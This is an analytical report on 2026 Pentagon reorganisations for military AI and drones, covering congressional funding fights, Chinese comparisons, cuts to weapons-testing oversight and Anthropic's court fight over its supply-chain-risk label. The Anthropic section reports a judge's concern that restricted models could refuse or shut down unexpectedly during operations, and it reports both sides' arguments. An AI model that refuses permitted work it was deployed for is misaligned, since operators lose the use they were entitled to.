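On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued three memoranda that made Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, the department's only chief technology officer. Hegseth complained that "Multiple organizations fight for the same mission," according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rolls out major reforms of R&D, AI*. Michael had already taken over the department's AI office and the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys from commercial technology companies, in August 2025. Hegseth also replaced three overlapping committees with a single group under Michael.

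One of the three memoranda, the AI strategy, set up seven projects, including AI agents for planning battles and chatbots for about three million staff. Each project has one leader, who must demonstrate progress to the deputy secretary and Michael every month and give users a first version within six months (Department of War, 2026).

The new power over data probably matters more than the projects. The AI office can now order any part of the department to release data to a cleared user with a valid purpose, and anyone who refuses must justify it to Michael within seven days. The law firm Holland & Knight describes a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not in a statute. Hegseth's list of possible barriers includes test and evaluation, so officials whose job is to speed up AI can set aside some of the department's rules for checking it. The same strategy requires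 contracts to permit "any lawful use" of AI, the kind of term at issue in the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic.

Michael's authority has legal limits. By law, the Defense Innovation Unit reports to the secretary, and the Strategic Capabilities Office, which finds new uses for existing weapons, reports to the deputy secretary. Only Congress can change that. According to Breaking Defense, neither office would probably get far by going around Michael while Hegseth and his deputy, Stephen Feinberg, support him. But a later secretary could undo the arrangement with another memorandum. Shanahan liked the reasoning behind the change but told Breaking Defense, "I predict friction ahead," because the lines between Michael and the offices below him had blurred.

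Congress was adding committees while Hegseth was removing them. According to LawAI, a legal research group, the defense act for 2026 requires senior officials to form an AI Futures Steering Committee to write policy on the risks of advanced AI. The act also requires a standard way to assess the AI models the Pentagon uses.

### From Replicator to a $54 billion request

The contest over autonomous weapons involves much more money. In August 2023 Hicks announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and people. It had about $500 million a year and mostly bought more of the systems the services were already developing. After two years, the Pentagon had delivered hundreds of systems.

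The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group grew out of Replicator. One of its main efforts is software that lets one operator command many kinds of drones at once by speaking or typing in plain language. In January 2026, the group, the Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit opened a contest worth up to $100 million for companies to build it. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* describes a series of increasingly difficult rounds, with companies dropping out if they fail to complete one.

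The group had received roughly $225 million for 2026. For 2027 the administration asked Congress to give it about $54 billion, some 240 times as much. Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Pentagon's New Drone Czar* puts the whole request for drones and defences against them at roughly $74 billion, three times the 2026 level. Subtracting the $20.6 billion for defences against drones leaves about $53 billion, close to the group's entire request. The administration apparently meant to put most of its drone money through one small organisation that was about a year old.

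### One manager and several exemptions

On 29 June 2026 Hegseth created a portfolio manager for unmanned systems, who reports to Feinberg. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) gives the manager authority over small and medium-sized drones, ground robots, nearly all unmanned boats, swarming software and defences against drones. Within that portfolio the manager has four main powers:

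- to refine requirements, in coordination with the services, and set technical and safety standards;
- to approve programmes and tell the services' contracting offices what to buy first;
- to change the services' budget requests for these systems, with Feinberg settling disputes;
- to oversee testing, decide when a system is ready for mass production, and stop the fielding of any system where the law allows.

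The manager has no authority over how commanders use the weapons, but Hegseth's order requires every part of the department to coordinate with the manager before discussing these programmes with Congress. This makes it harder for a service to take its case to Congress, as Navy officers did in 1949 when they argued against the B-36 before the House.

The order exempts all current major acquisition programmes and the Navy's medium-sized unmanned ship. Inside Unmanned Systems names three aircraft that stay with the services: the MQ-25, which refuels planes from carriers; the MQ-4 Triton, a Navy surveillance drone; and the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which will fly alongside fighters. The services therefore kept the expensive systems that come closest to replacing crewed aircraft and ships, and lost control of cheap ones that many units might use. Whether they bargained for this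 can only be inferred, and Hegseth may simply have wanted to avoid disrupting programmes already under way.

Hegseth had used the same kind of post three times in the previous year, for missile defence, submarines and a group of Air Force programmes, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth creates autonomy czar to manage almost all drone efforts*. The missile-defence post is probably the closest precedent, because its holder also has to connect programmes from different services.

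One manager now has to deliver drones quickly, write their safety standards and judge whether they are ready. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict when it was legally required to both promote and regulate nuclear power. The manager can halt a system, which is a safeguard, but having to report progress every month is a strong reason not to.

### The case for one command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth went further and announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star general or admiral, the highest rank in peacetime. A team called Project Agincourt has until 1 October 2027 to get the command started. The team's leaders are Owen West, a former Marine and energy trader who took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. They also run the portfolio manager's office, which had gone at least a month without a head.

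Hegseth presents the Autonomous Warfare Command as a way for the military to learn from Ukraine. According to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), he told troops at Quantico, Virginia, that the lesson of Ukraine is the need for "a purpose-built system that maximizes the ability to adapt", and that no single type of drone wins wars. He wants operators, engineers and companies to work together and change weapons in rapid cycles. The usual process separates them, because a service writes a requirement, a programme office buys the equipment and a unit gets it years later. Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", which would let it buy equipment as well as direct forces. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress* reports that he also argued that "lasting change must be anchored in military command structures", because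 civilian leaders can supply only direction and urgency.

Special Operations Command is the best precedent. Congress created it after the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran in 1980, because the services had treated special forces as a sideline. Its commander has a separate budget and can buy equipment that only special forces need. A service may be equally unenthusiastic about cheap drones if they compete with the ships and aircraft around which officers build their careers. The Air Force was slow to pursue long-range missiles in the 1950s, which lends some support to that worry.

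Special forces, however, are a distinct group with their own missions, whereas infantry, artillery crews, pilots and sailors all use drones. Mark Cancian of the Center for Strategic and International Studies argued that a separate command should not run drone operations for all the services, because drones have to work closely with the units around them. In The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Insiders Call BS on Hegseth's Big Project*, he preferred something like the Missile Defense Agency, which develops a system and hands it to a service. John Ferrari, a retired Army general, thought nobody on a panel that included Hegseth knew how to build such a command.

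West and Strasiser answered part of Cancian's objection in a letter of 19 October. According to MeriTalk, they promised that commanders in each region would choose their own mix of systems, since the Pacific and Europe need different ones, and that systems would be expanded or cut based on how they performed in exercises and combat. If they keep that promise, the command would mostly supply equipment and trained people. They have not explained who would decide when two regions want the same scarce drones.

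### The services' own organisations

The Army issued its own plan on 1 October, the day after Hegseth's speech. Adam Telle, the acting Army secretary, ordered the creation of an Army Futures and Autonomous Systems Command and told the service's acquisition chief to put one office in charge of buying priority systems, according to Military Times' *Autonomy dominates the US Army's 2026 conference in Washington* (2026). The order also creates units for autonomous systems within the armour, artillery, aviation, engineering and supply forces, and sets a fiscal 2028 deadline for several new weapons.

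National Law Review treats Telle's order as the clearest example so far of a service carrying out Hegseth's plan. The order could also be an attempt to claim the mission, much as the Army strengthened its case for the Jupiter missile by building one. The timing fits both readings. If Hegseth's command asks for authority over the Army's new buying office, the Army's response will be better evidence, because an Army that only wanted to help would have less reason to refuse.

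Every service will set up a component command, a headquarters that supplies its forces to the joint command, according to a report from a 14 October panel (Myers and Tucker 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*). Most combatant commands work this way. But Cyber Command also relies on the services for its people, and the services' promotion systems have made it hard to keep skilled people. Hegseth has ordered new career specialties for autonomous systems in each service. These may help, but officers on promotion boards will still come from the older branches.

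The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, for which the administration requested $54 billion in the spring, has moved again. According to *Breaking Defense Reports on AUSA 2026, Autonomy Push and Army Modernization Challenges* (2026), officials said in October that a new task force inside Special Operations Command had absorbed it. The task force is expected to handle operational testing, training and deployment, and the manager's office to handle technology and earlier testing, according to National Law Review.

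### Congress and the money

The Senate Armed Services Committee had proposed a command first. Section 917 of its defense bill for 2027, which the committee approved 18 to 9 in June, would allow the Pentagon to create a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command. The command would have its own budget line, component commands from each service, dedicated careers and authority to test systems. Its buying powers would be narrower than those Hegseth wants and aimed mainly at commercial drones. Committee staff said they had drawn on the examples of Ukraine, which created a separate branch for unmanned systems in 2024, and Russia, which did the same in 2025.

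The Air & Space Forces Association, which supports the Air Force and Space Force, objected on 30 June that the command "would greatly complicate" how every service develops, buys and uses drones. Inside Unmanned Systems also quotes a congressional staff member on an unresolved argument within the Pentagon between officials who want central control while a technology is young, with the services taking over later, and officials who want a permanent command. Temporary central control is attractive in principle, but it could become permanent. The government also meant Cyber Command's dual-hat arrangement with the NSA to be temporary, and it has lasted since 2010.

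Hegseth signed the order creating the portfolio manager about three weeks after the Senate committee's vote, and Inside Unmanned Systems asked whether he meant to make the Senate's command unnecessary. The timing is weak evidence that he was trying to block it, because the order does not mention the proposal and by September he was asking for a similar command himself. He may have changed his mind, or wanted a command whose powers he could shape.

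The House has been less enthusiastic about AUTOWARCOM. Its Armed Services Committee approved a separate bill in early June (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026), and only the Senate committee's version contains Section 917. In December, the House committee's chairman, Mike Rogers, signalled that the command might run into trouble (Defense Daily, *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*). The command's prospects also depend on the poor relationship between Congress and the Pentagon. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between them.

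In early December 2026 the leaders of the two committees were still working on a final text, so the command had no backing in law. Democrats will take control of both chambers in January.

According to National Law Review, the president can create a combatant command under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, as Trump did with Space Command in 2019. The commander would still need Senate confirmation, and separate budget and buying powers may need legislation. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that West and Strasiser planned for this in a 30 November memorandum, in case Congress does not act. They wrote that without new legislation the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". They plan to send Trump a nominee by 7 January, so the confirmation vote will almost certainly fall to the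 new Democratic Senate.

Money is the larger obstacle. The administration included more than $50 billion for unmanned systems in a separate request for at least $350 billion, which it hoped to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that requires only a simple majority in the Senate. Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*, reported in October that the bill might not pass. Even leading Republican appropriators disliked funding top priorities that way, according to Defense Daily's *Hegseth Pushes For Reconciliation With At Least $350 Billion For Defense* (2026). On 5 December Russell Vought, the White House budget director, conceded that the plan would probably not succeed and said the administration would look for "different vehicles" (Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*).

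Drones would still get some money under the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, which recommends almost $92 billion more than the regular request for a list of priorities that includes drones and defences against them. The committee wrote that "one-time infusions of cash alone" would not bring progress in these fields. But regular appropriations usually go to established programmes, most of which belong to the services. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported that House and Senate leaders had not agreed on total defense spending and that stopgap funding would expire on 11 December.

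### What each outcome would change

The table compares four possible outcomes. Only the first column describes rules already in force. The others are inferences from the proposals and from how Special Operations Command and the Missile Defense Agency work.

| | Portfolio manager, no command | Command without new legislation | Command with service-like powers | Development agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
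| Who writes requirements | Manager, with the services | Manager, with the command representing users | Command | Agency, with the services |
| Who buys | Services, as the manager directs | Services, as the manager directs | Command, except for systems that the services keep | Agency at first, services later |
| Who trains operators | Services | Services, through component commands | Command sets the standard; services supply most of the people | Services |
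| Who answers for a failure | Manager for the system, field commander for its use | The same, with the new commander sharing responsibility for readiness | New commander for the system and training, field commander for its use | Agency for the design, services for training, field commander for use |

Suppose a swarm's software mistakes an ambulance for an artillery vehicle and attacks it. Under the current rules, investigators would ask why the manager had declared the swarm ready, whether the service had trained its crew to check targets, and why the field commander used it near a hospital. Each party could blame the others. Under a powerful command, one officer would be responsible for the equipment and the training, so it would be easier to identify who should fix them. But that officer would also control much of the evidence about what went wrong.

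Separating developers from users does not guarantee careful testing either. The Missile Defense Agency began installing its long-range interceptors in 2004 before it had tested them under realistic conditions, and the next two intercept attempts failed. None of the four outcomes includes a tester independent of the organisation that wants the weapon. The Senate's version would give the command itself authority to test.

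A single owner also changes the risk of error. If three services buy different software, a hidden flaw may affect only one of them, but their drones may be unable to share information. A common standard lets the drones share information but can spread a flaw to every service. The manager could reduce that risk by requiring shared communications while letting units buy competing software for recognising targets. The October letter's promise of a different mix in each region would allow this.

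### China's reorganisations

China's armed forces belong to the Communist Party and answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. Xi can create a command without a legislature's approval, and the services cannot openly lobby against him. On 31 December 2015 he launched the Strategic Support Force, which took over space, cyber and electronic warfare units from several old headquarters departments. It combined cyber espionage and cyber attack in one organisation, a closer union than the US "dual-hat" arrangement, in which one officer leads both the National Security Agency and Cyber Command.

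In April 2024 Xi Jinping dissolved the Strategic Support Force. Its space and cyber units became the Aerospace Force and the Cyberspace Force, and a new Information Support Force took charge of military networks. All three report directly to the Central Military Commission.

Chinese officials announced the new structure but did not say what had been wrong with the old one. Some foreign analysts infer that the units never worked together well, others that the Strategic Support Force was an unnecessary layer between the units and the Commission. Corruption is another possibility, since investigators had already brought down several senior officers elsewhere in the armed forces. The unnecessary layer fits the result best, because the reform removed it, but Xi could have had more than one reason. The force survived for a little over eight years, which shows that one-man control can create a joint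 organisation quickly without making it last.

No public document identifies a single Chinese office in charge of military AI. The Central Military Commission's departments for equipment and for science and technology, the Academy of Military Sciences, which runs research centres for AI and unmanned systems, and the services that buy the weapons all have a part in it. China may have a secret coordinating body, but the public evidence suggests that responsibility is divided. The Party's proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan call for faster development of unmanned and "intelligent" forces but do not name an office responsible for them.

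State-owned groups dominate arms production in China, each with its own field, such as aircraft, missiles, electronics or ground vehicles. In 1999 the government split five large arms corporations into ten so that they would compete. Each pair tended to divide the products between them instead, and the government later merged the aircraft makers again, and then the shipbuilders. For decades the military also paid firms their costs plus about 5%, so finding a cheaper method reduced a firm's profit. A firm that cut the cost of building a radar from 100 million yuan to 80 million would earn 4 million instead of 5 million.

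The Party has tried to open this system to private technology companies through a policy called military-civil fusion. Private firms had trouble getting the licences and secrecy clearances that arms work requires, and military buyers already knew the state groups. In 2017 Xi set up a commission, which he chaired himself, to coordinate the ministries, the armed forces and industry. His decision to chair it suggests that ordinary instructions were not enough because the agencies involved were protecting their own authority. This inference fits the Party's repeated complaints about institutional barriers.

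Contracts provide firmer evidence that private companies can supply AI to the Chinese military. CSET researchers examined 343 AI equipment contracts published in 2020 by Chinese military units and state arms firms, and found that most suppliers were private companies, many founded after 2010. A later CSET study of notices from 2023 and 2024 also found many newer firms among the suppliers, although state groups and research institutes still won the most contracts. But public notices leave out classified purchases, where state groups probably have a larger share, and a count of suppliers does not show who builds the most important systems.

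Since 2023, investigations have removed many of the officials who ran China's weapons buying. Li Shangfu, who had headed the equipment department, lost his post as defence minister that October, and the Party expelled him in 2024. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the Commission's senior vice-chairman, who had run the same department before Li. The effect on AI is uncertain. The purges may break up relationships that favoured the state groups. They may also make officers more cautious, because a contract with a little-known start-up is harder to defend to an investigator than one with a state-owned company. If caution is the stronger effect, the share of contracts going to newer firms should fall in the notices published after 2024.

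## What different parts of government are learning about military AI

Hegseth's reorganisations determine who buys military AI and who commands the units that use it, but they have less effect on what people learn from using it. That learning is uneven. Staff who choose targets have seen software multiply their output within a few years, while Army helicopter units spent a decade trying to work with a drone that some of them left behind when they deployed.

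### Fast in headquarters, slow in the field

In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) drew on his service as an Army aviation officer and on interviews with people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, defence companies and universities. He describes eight kinds of obstacle: technical limits, military culture, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, testing, fitting new equipment into units, and the time that human approval takes. Interviews can show why a programme went wrong but not how common the problem is. Steckler also concentrated on autonomous drones, which are among the hardest cases, so the military probably adopts office software faster than his study suggests.

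Adoption has been quickest in targeting. An official at the intelligence agency that took over most of Project Maven said that image-recognition software had raised the number of targets staff could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude, Anthropic's language model, had raised it to 5,000. The agency has an interest in Maven's success, and its figures measure staff work more than combat. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, or about 340 a day, so processing probably no longer limited the campaign.

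The Army's experience with the Shadow, a remotely operated reconnaissance drone, was very different. From 2014 the Army paired Shadows with Apache attack helicopters. The drone took a long time to launch and could not fly in wind and rain that the Apaches could handle, and the helicopter crews were too busy to manage it. A former Shadow operator told Steckler that infantry units had considered the same drone a "valued asset" but that aviation units thought it "just a liability". Some units left their Shadows at home. The Army nevertheless kept the programme until 2025, and was still publishing papers praising it months after announcing its end. Steckler's own squadron won an award as the top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the pairing. The Shadow was not an AI system, but the Army was slow to learn from it for reasons that also apply to AI. Officers gained by reporting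 success, and junior leaders had no good way to report failure.

In 2024, while the Navy was fighting the Houthis off Yemen, a warship captain put off installing an AI-based software update because of doubts about relying on it in combat. The delay was arguably sensible, since the Navy had not supplied doctrine or training for it.

### Four services, several command systems

The services are also learning on different software. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Feinberg made Maven an established programme and, in effect, the common system for linking the services' sensors and weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes what the services have built on top of it or beside it:

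- The Marine Corps has a licence for Maven under a project of its own, Dynamis.
- The Navy's equivalent is Overmatch.
- The Air Force is building what it calls the Advanced Battle Management System.
- The Army has a Maven contract but is also paying teams led by Lockheed Martin and Anduril to develop prototypes for a separate programme, Next Generation Command and Control.

Drone makers add to the problem by supplying control software that works only with their own drones. An Army drone that spots a target may therefore be unable to alert a Navy weapon that is closer.

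Rivalry only partly explains why the services build their own systems. Maven's developers built it for intelligence and targeting. It does not plan missions, keep aircraft out of one another's way or direct thousands of drones at once, so the services need other software for those tasks. But using separate systems also divides the evidence about how well the software works. If the Navy's software confuses two kinds of vehicle, the Army may not hear about it or be able to tell whether its own software has the same flaw. In May 2026 the Army brought large contractors to Fort Carson in Colorado to make their systems exchange data, which CSIS considers a useful patch on a fragmented design.

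A council meant to help the Pentagon's components share what they had learned stopped meeting from late 2024 until August 2025. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined it in a report of 14 October 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *GAO*, officials from four components told GAO that they had run into problems during the gap that more collaboration could have eased, and six of the ten components surveyed said that sharing resources and good practice would help them. As of April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were incomplete. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) also reports that the office in charge had filled only three of its ten posts by February. Officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest during the reorganisation under Emil Michael.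 The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to address the staffing and give the council a charter.

The Pentagon's inspector general is evaluating the services' weapons against small drones, which is related to military AI but is not an audit of it, and has not reported any findings. In April 2026 the office announced that it would check whether the services were following a joint task force's policy on testing, buying and using these weapons. On 8 June it changed the objective to finding gaps in how well the weapons work together, according to its *Evaluation of the Interoperability of DoW Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems (C-UAS)* (2026). The new objective no longer mentions whether the services follow common rules for testing.

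### What operators, testers, lawyers and buyers conclude

The evidence for what each group has learned comes from interviews, audits, official directives and public statements. None of it comes from a representative survey of officers, so it shows only what some people in each job think.

Operators value speed and judge a tool by whether it works for them. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, describes an American soldier on a Pacific exercise who paired a reconnaissance drone with an attack drone to improve targeting, a tactic no one had ordered or taught. Kreps calls this "shadow" adoption and warns that commanders may lose track of which tools their units use. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that when a new drone fails, "we simply stop using it." Testing tools this way works for a cheap drone with a human pilot, but it is much more dangerous when the software chooses targets.

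Testers worry about how systems perform in unfamiliar conditions. Steckler reports that versions of the best object-recognition models that fit on a small device perform about 30% worse than the models do in the laboratory. US Marines once fooled an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes. The Switchblade drone, which made up most of the Replicator programme's deliveries, had done poorly in Ukraine because its initial testing had not prepared it for the heavy jamming there.

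Lawyers ask who is responsible for a decision to use force. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", without specifying which levels are appropriate. In *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology* (2026), Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point giving his own opinion, points out that the law of war judges expected civilian harm one strike at a time. If software finds ten times as many lawful targets, and each strike carries the same acceptable risk to civilians, the total harm can rise tenfold without anyone breaking the law.

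The operators' faster pace also makes the lawyers' question harder to answer. Suppose a person needs ten minutes to check a proposed target properly. Checking 100 targets would take about 17 hours, or slightly more than an eight-hour day for two people. Checking 5,000 would take 833 hours, or an eight-hour day for more than 100 people. If the staff has not grown that much, either people are spending less time on each check or they are not checking many of the targets.

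Buyers worry about depending on one supplier. In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, still thought in May 2026 that the department had relied too much on a single company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*. Using several suppliers reduces this risk, but testers then have to check several models, each with its own updates.

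### How failures come to light

Companies test their own software first, and each service has an agency that runs field trials. Above them is the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983. It reviews test plans for major programmes and reports to the defense secretary and Congress. The law requires realistic combat testing by typical users, so this office is the main independent way the rest of the government learns of a failure in one programme.

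Testing AI takes many trials. If software makes a serious error with probability p each time, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without one is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a system makes an error in 1% of trials, the chance of seeing no errors falls below 5% only after 299 trials. Testers therefore need about 300 flawless trials to be reasonably confident that the error rate is under 1%, and the result holds only for the conditions they tested. If a software update changes how the system behaves, they have to start again.

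In May 2025 Hegseth cut the Pentagon's testing office. Accounts of the size of the cut differ because they start from different totals. GAO counted 126 authorised civilian posts, which Hegseth reduced to 30, a cut of 76% (Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026)). The office actually had 94 people at the time, 82 of them civilians, and Hegseth's order left room for about 45, including military staff, a cut of about half (Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025)). Steckler puts the cuts at 74% of staff and 80% of the budget. Staffing had recovered to 45 positions by September 2025.

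Hegseth wrote in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that the law did not require. He expected to save $300 million a year. The order ended contractor support within seven days, which probably accounts for much of the savings because the office was small. In November 2025 he defended the wider policy of buying faster, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The argument is reasonable if a late weapon causes more deaths than a faulty one, as Ukraine has sometimes found, but someone has to measure the faults to know which is worse.

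The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 a year later, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. GAO found that some had finished testing and that the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others, so the staff cut does not explain the whole fall. Remaining staff told GAO that they were covering more weapons, often outside their own field, and that electronic warfare, including the kind of jamming that hampered the Switchblade, was a gap. Only 15 of roughly 110 programmes in the Pentagon's fast-track system were on the list in February 2026, and staff feared that the services could use that system to avoid tests the law requires. GAO found a greater risk that faulty weapons would reach troops but did not confirm a case of this happening.

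The office has also taken its annual reports off the public internet, including old ones. A defense official said foreign adversaries could use AI to compile the reports into a detailed picture of American weaknesses (Military Times, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026). That danger is real, but the law already addresses it by requiring an unclassified version whenever a report is classified, as Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross pointed out in an August 2026 letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

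The Commerce Department also tests AI, but for other dangers. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, works with companies under voluntary agreements and examines whether a model could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological or chemical weapons. In August 2026 the administration told the largest AI companies that the government would review new models for some of the same dangers, including the ability to break into classified systems, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. The reviews exempt open models, which users can modify, and would not show whether a drone's software can tell an ambulance from an artillery vehicle.

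Intelligence agencies learn things about AI that other departments cannot. The NSA has been using Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, to test the military's defences and look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. The results are useful to anyone who defends a network, but the NSA has the same reasons to keep them secret as it does for the flaws its own hackers find.

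### When companies hold the expertise

The Atomic Energy Commission could put a coded lock on a bomb because its own laboratories had designed the bomb. But companies design the restrictions on commercial AI models, and officials may discover them only when a model refuses a task. Government staff can test how a model behaves, but they did not train it and cannot easily tell why it behaves that way. As a result, they often lack the background knowledge that absorptive capacity depends on.

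Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, argue that a government cannot have all the private expertise and all the control it wants at once. Companies tend to innovate faster when officials leave them alone, but they may then refuse to build what the government wants or sell it to a rival. Strict rules reduce that risk but also slow innovation somewhat. They traced American policy on autonomous weapons through four approaches: building expertise jointly with companies, regulating them lightly, building expertise inside the government, and regulating companies strictly. Rapid technical change pushes officials to give companies more freedom, while rivalry with other states pushes them to take more control. Officials are never satisfied for long, so they keep reforming the system.

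A company's employees can also withdraw their expertise. In 2018 thousands of Google staff protested against its work on Maven, and Google did not renew the contract. The company dropped its ban on using AI for weapons in 2025.

### The Anthropic dispute

Anthropic supplied a version of Claude for the Pentagon's classified networks. According to Pentagon officials, the company first presented 25 pages of restrictions on its use. Months of negotiation reduced these to two, which barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes", including the most sensitive military and intelligence work, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

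Hegseth's January strategy made "any lawful use" a required term. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept the term, arguing that Raytheon does not dictate how the military uses its missiles. Anthropic refused on 26 February, saying that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance would violate fundamental rights.

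On 27 February Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop working with it. Less than 24 hours later, Sullivan writes, the military used Claude when it began operations against Iran. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). No American company had received this designation before (Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026)).

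Using the model during the removal period makes it harder to believe that the danger was urgent, although it did not break the order, and replacing software at the start of a war would have been risky.

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. They reached opposite results.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A statute on Pentagon purchasing | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
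| Decision | Judge Rita Lin, for Anthropic, in August 2026 | Appeals panel, 2–1 for the Pentagon, on 25 September 2026 |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To make a "public example" of a critic | Because contract talks had failed |
| Effect | Struck down one designation and blocked Trump's government-wide ban | Left the other in force, so the Pentagon can bar Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for it |

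The appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with the California conclusions, because the laws differ (myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). But the two courts disagreed on the reason for the designation.

The government argues that a supplier's influence over a model is itself a risk. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and can issue new versions, so it might prevent the model from doing something the Pentagon considers lawful and necessary. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, raised the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. He accepted that the company's intentions might be noble but held that the law concerns what a supplier does, whatever its reasons.

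Anthropic replied that the law is aimed at malicious suppliers. The statute refers to someone who may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product, and Hegseth had found no malice. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson agreed that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the classified version after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority thought it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

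Both sides have a point. A commander should not discover a supplier's limits in the middle of an operation, and voters cannot remove a company's executives. But every company that trains and updates a model has the same influence, including those that accept "any lawful use", because a contract clause does not reveal what is in the training. The Pentagon can guard against this with any supplier by testing each version and keeping a replacement ready. Ending the contract would also have dealt with a supplier the Pentagon distrusted, without affecting other contractors' work as the designation does.

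Other parts of the government took different approaches. In mid-July the Air Force told contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control software by 1 September, then within a month told them to stand by. The NSA kept using Mythos experimentally, and a recently departed senior official said that stopping would have been "unilateral disarmament". Pentagon officials said they had replaced Claude in nearly all their systems and no longer used it in Maven. The agencies acted differently because Hegseth wanted to establish who sets the terms, while the NSA wanted the best available tool for finding flaws.

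On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026)). Two days later, Michael said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk because it ruled out battlefield management and weapons development (Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). His description of Anthropic's restrictions was broader than the two limits over which the talks broke down.

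### Does military AI spread like any other technology?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology", which will spread gradually, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change and wary of risk. They make an exception for the military, and Sullivan explains why it might differ. Armed forces fear falling behind an enemy, much of the harm from their mistakes falls on taxpayers and foreign civilians, and secrecy keeps outsiders from finding errors. Sullivan also points to the Pentagon's AI strategy, under which staff are to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not behave quite as intended. Kreps adds that tools now reach combat within months, while earlier weapons took years.

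Steckler's evidence supports the opposite conclusion. The Army took 12 years to replace a fitness test, and Replicator fell far short of its target. Officials who worked on Replicator blamed the shortfall partly on the services, which controlled the money, insisted on using their existing contracts and chose the aircraft by committee.

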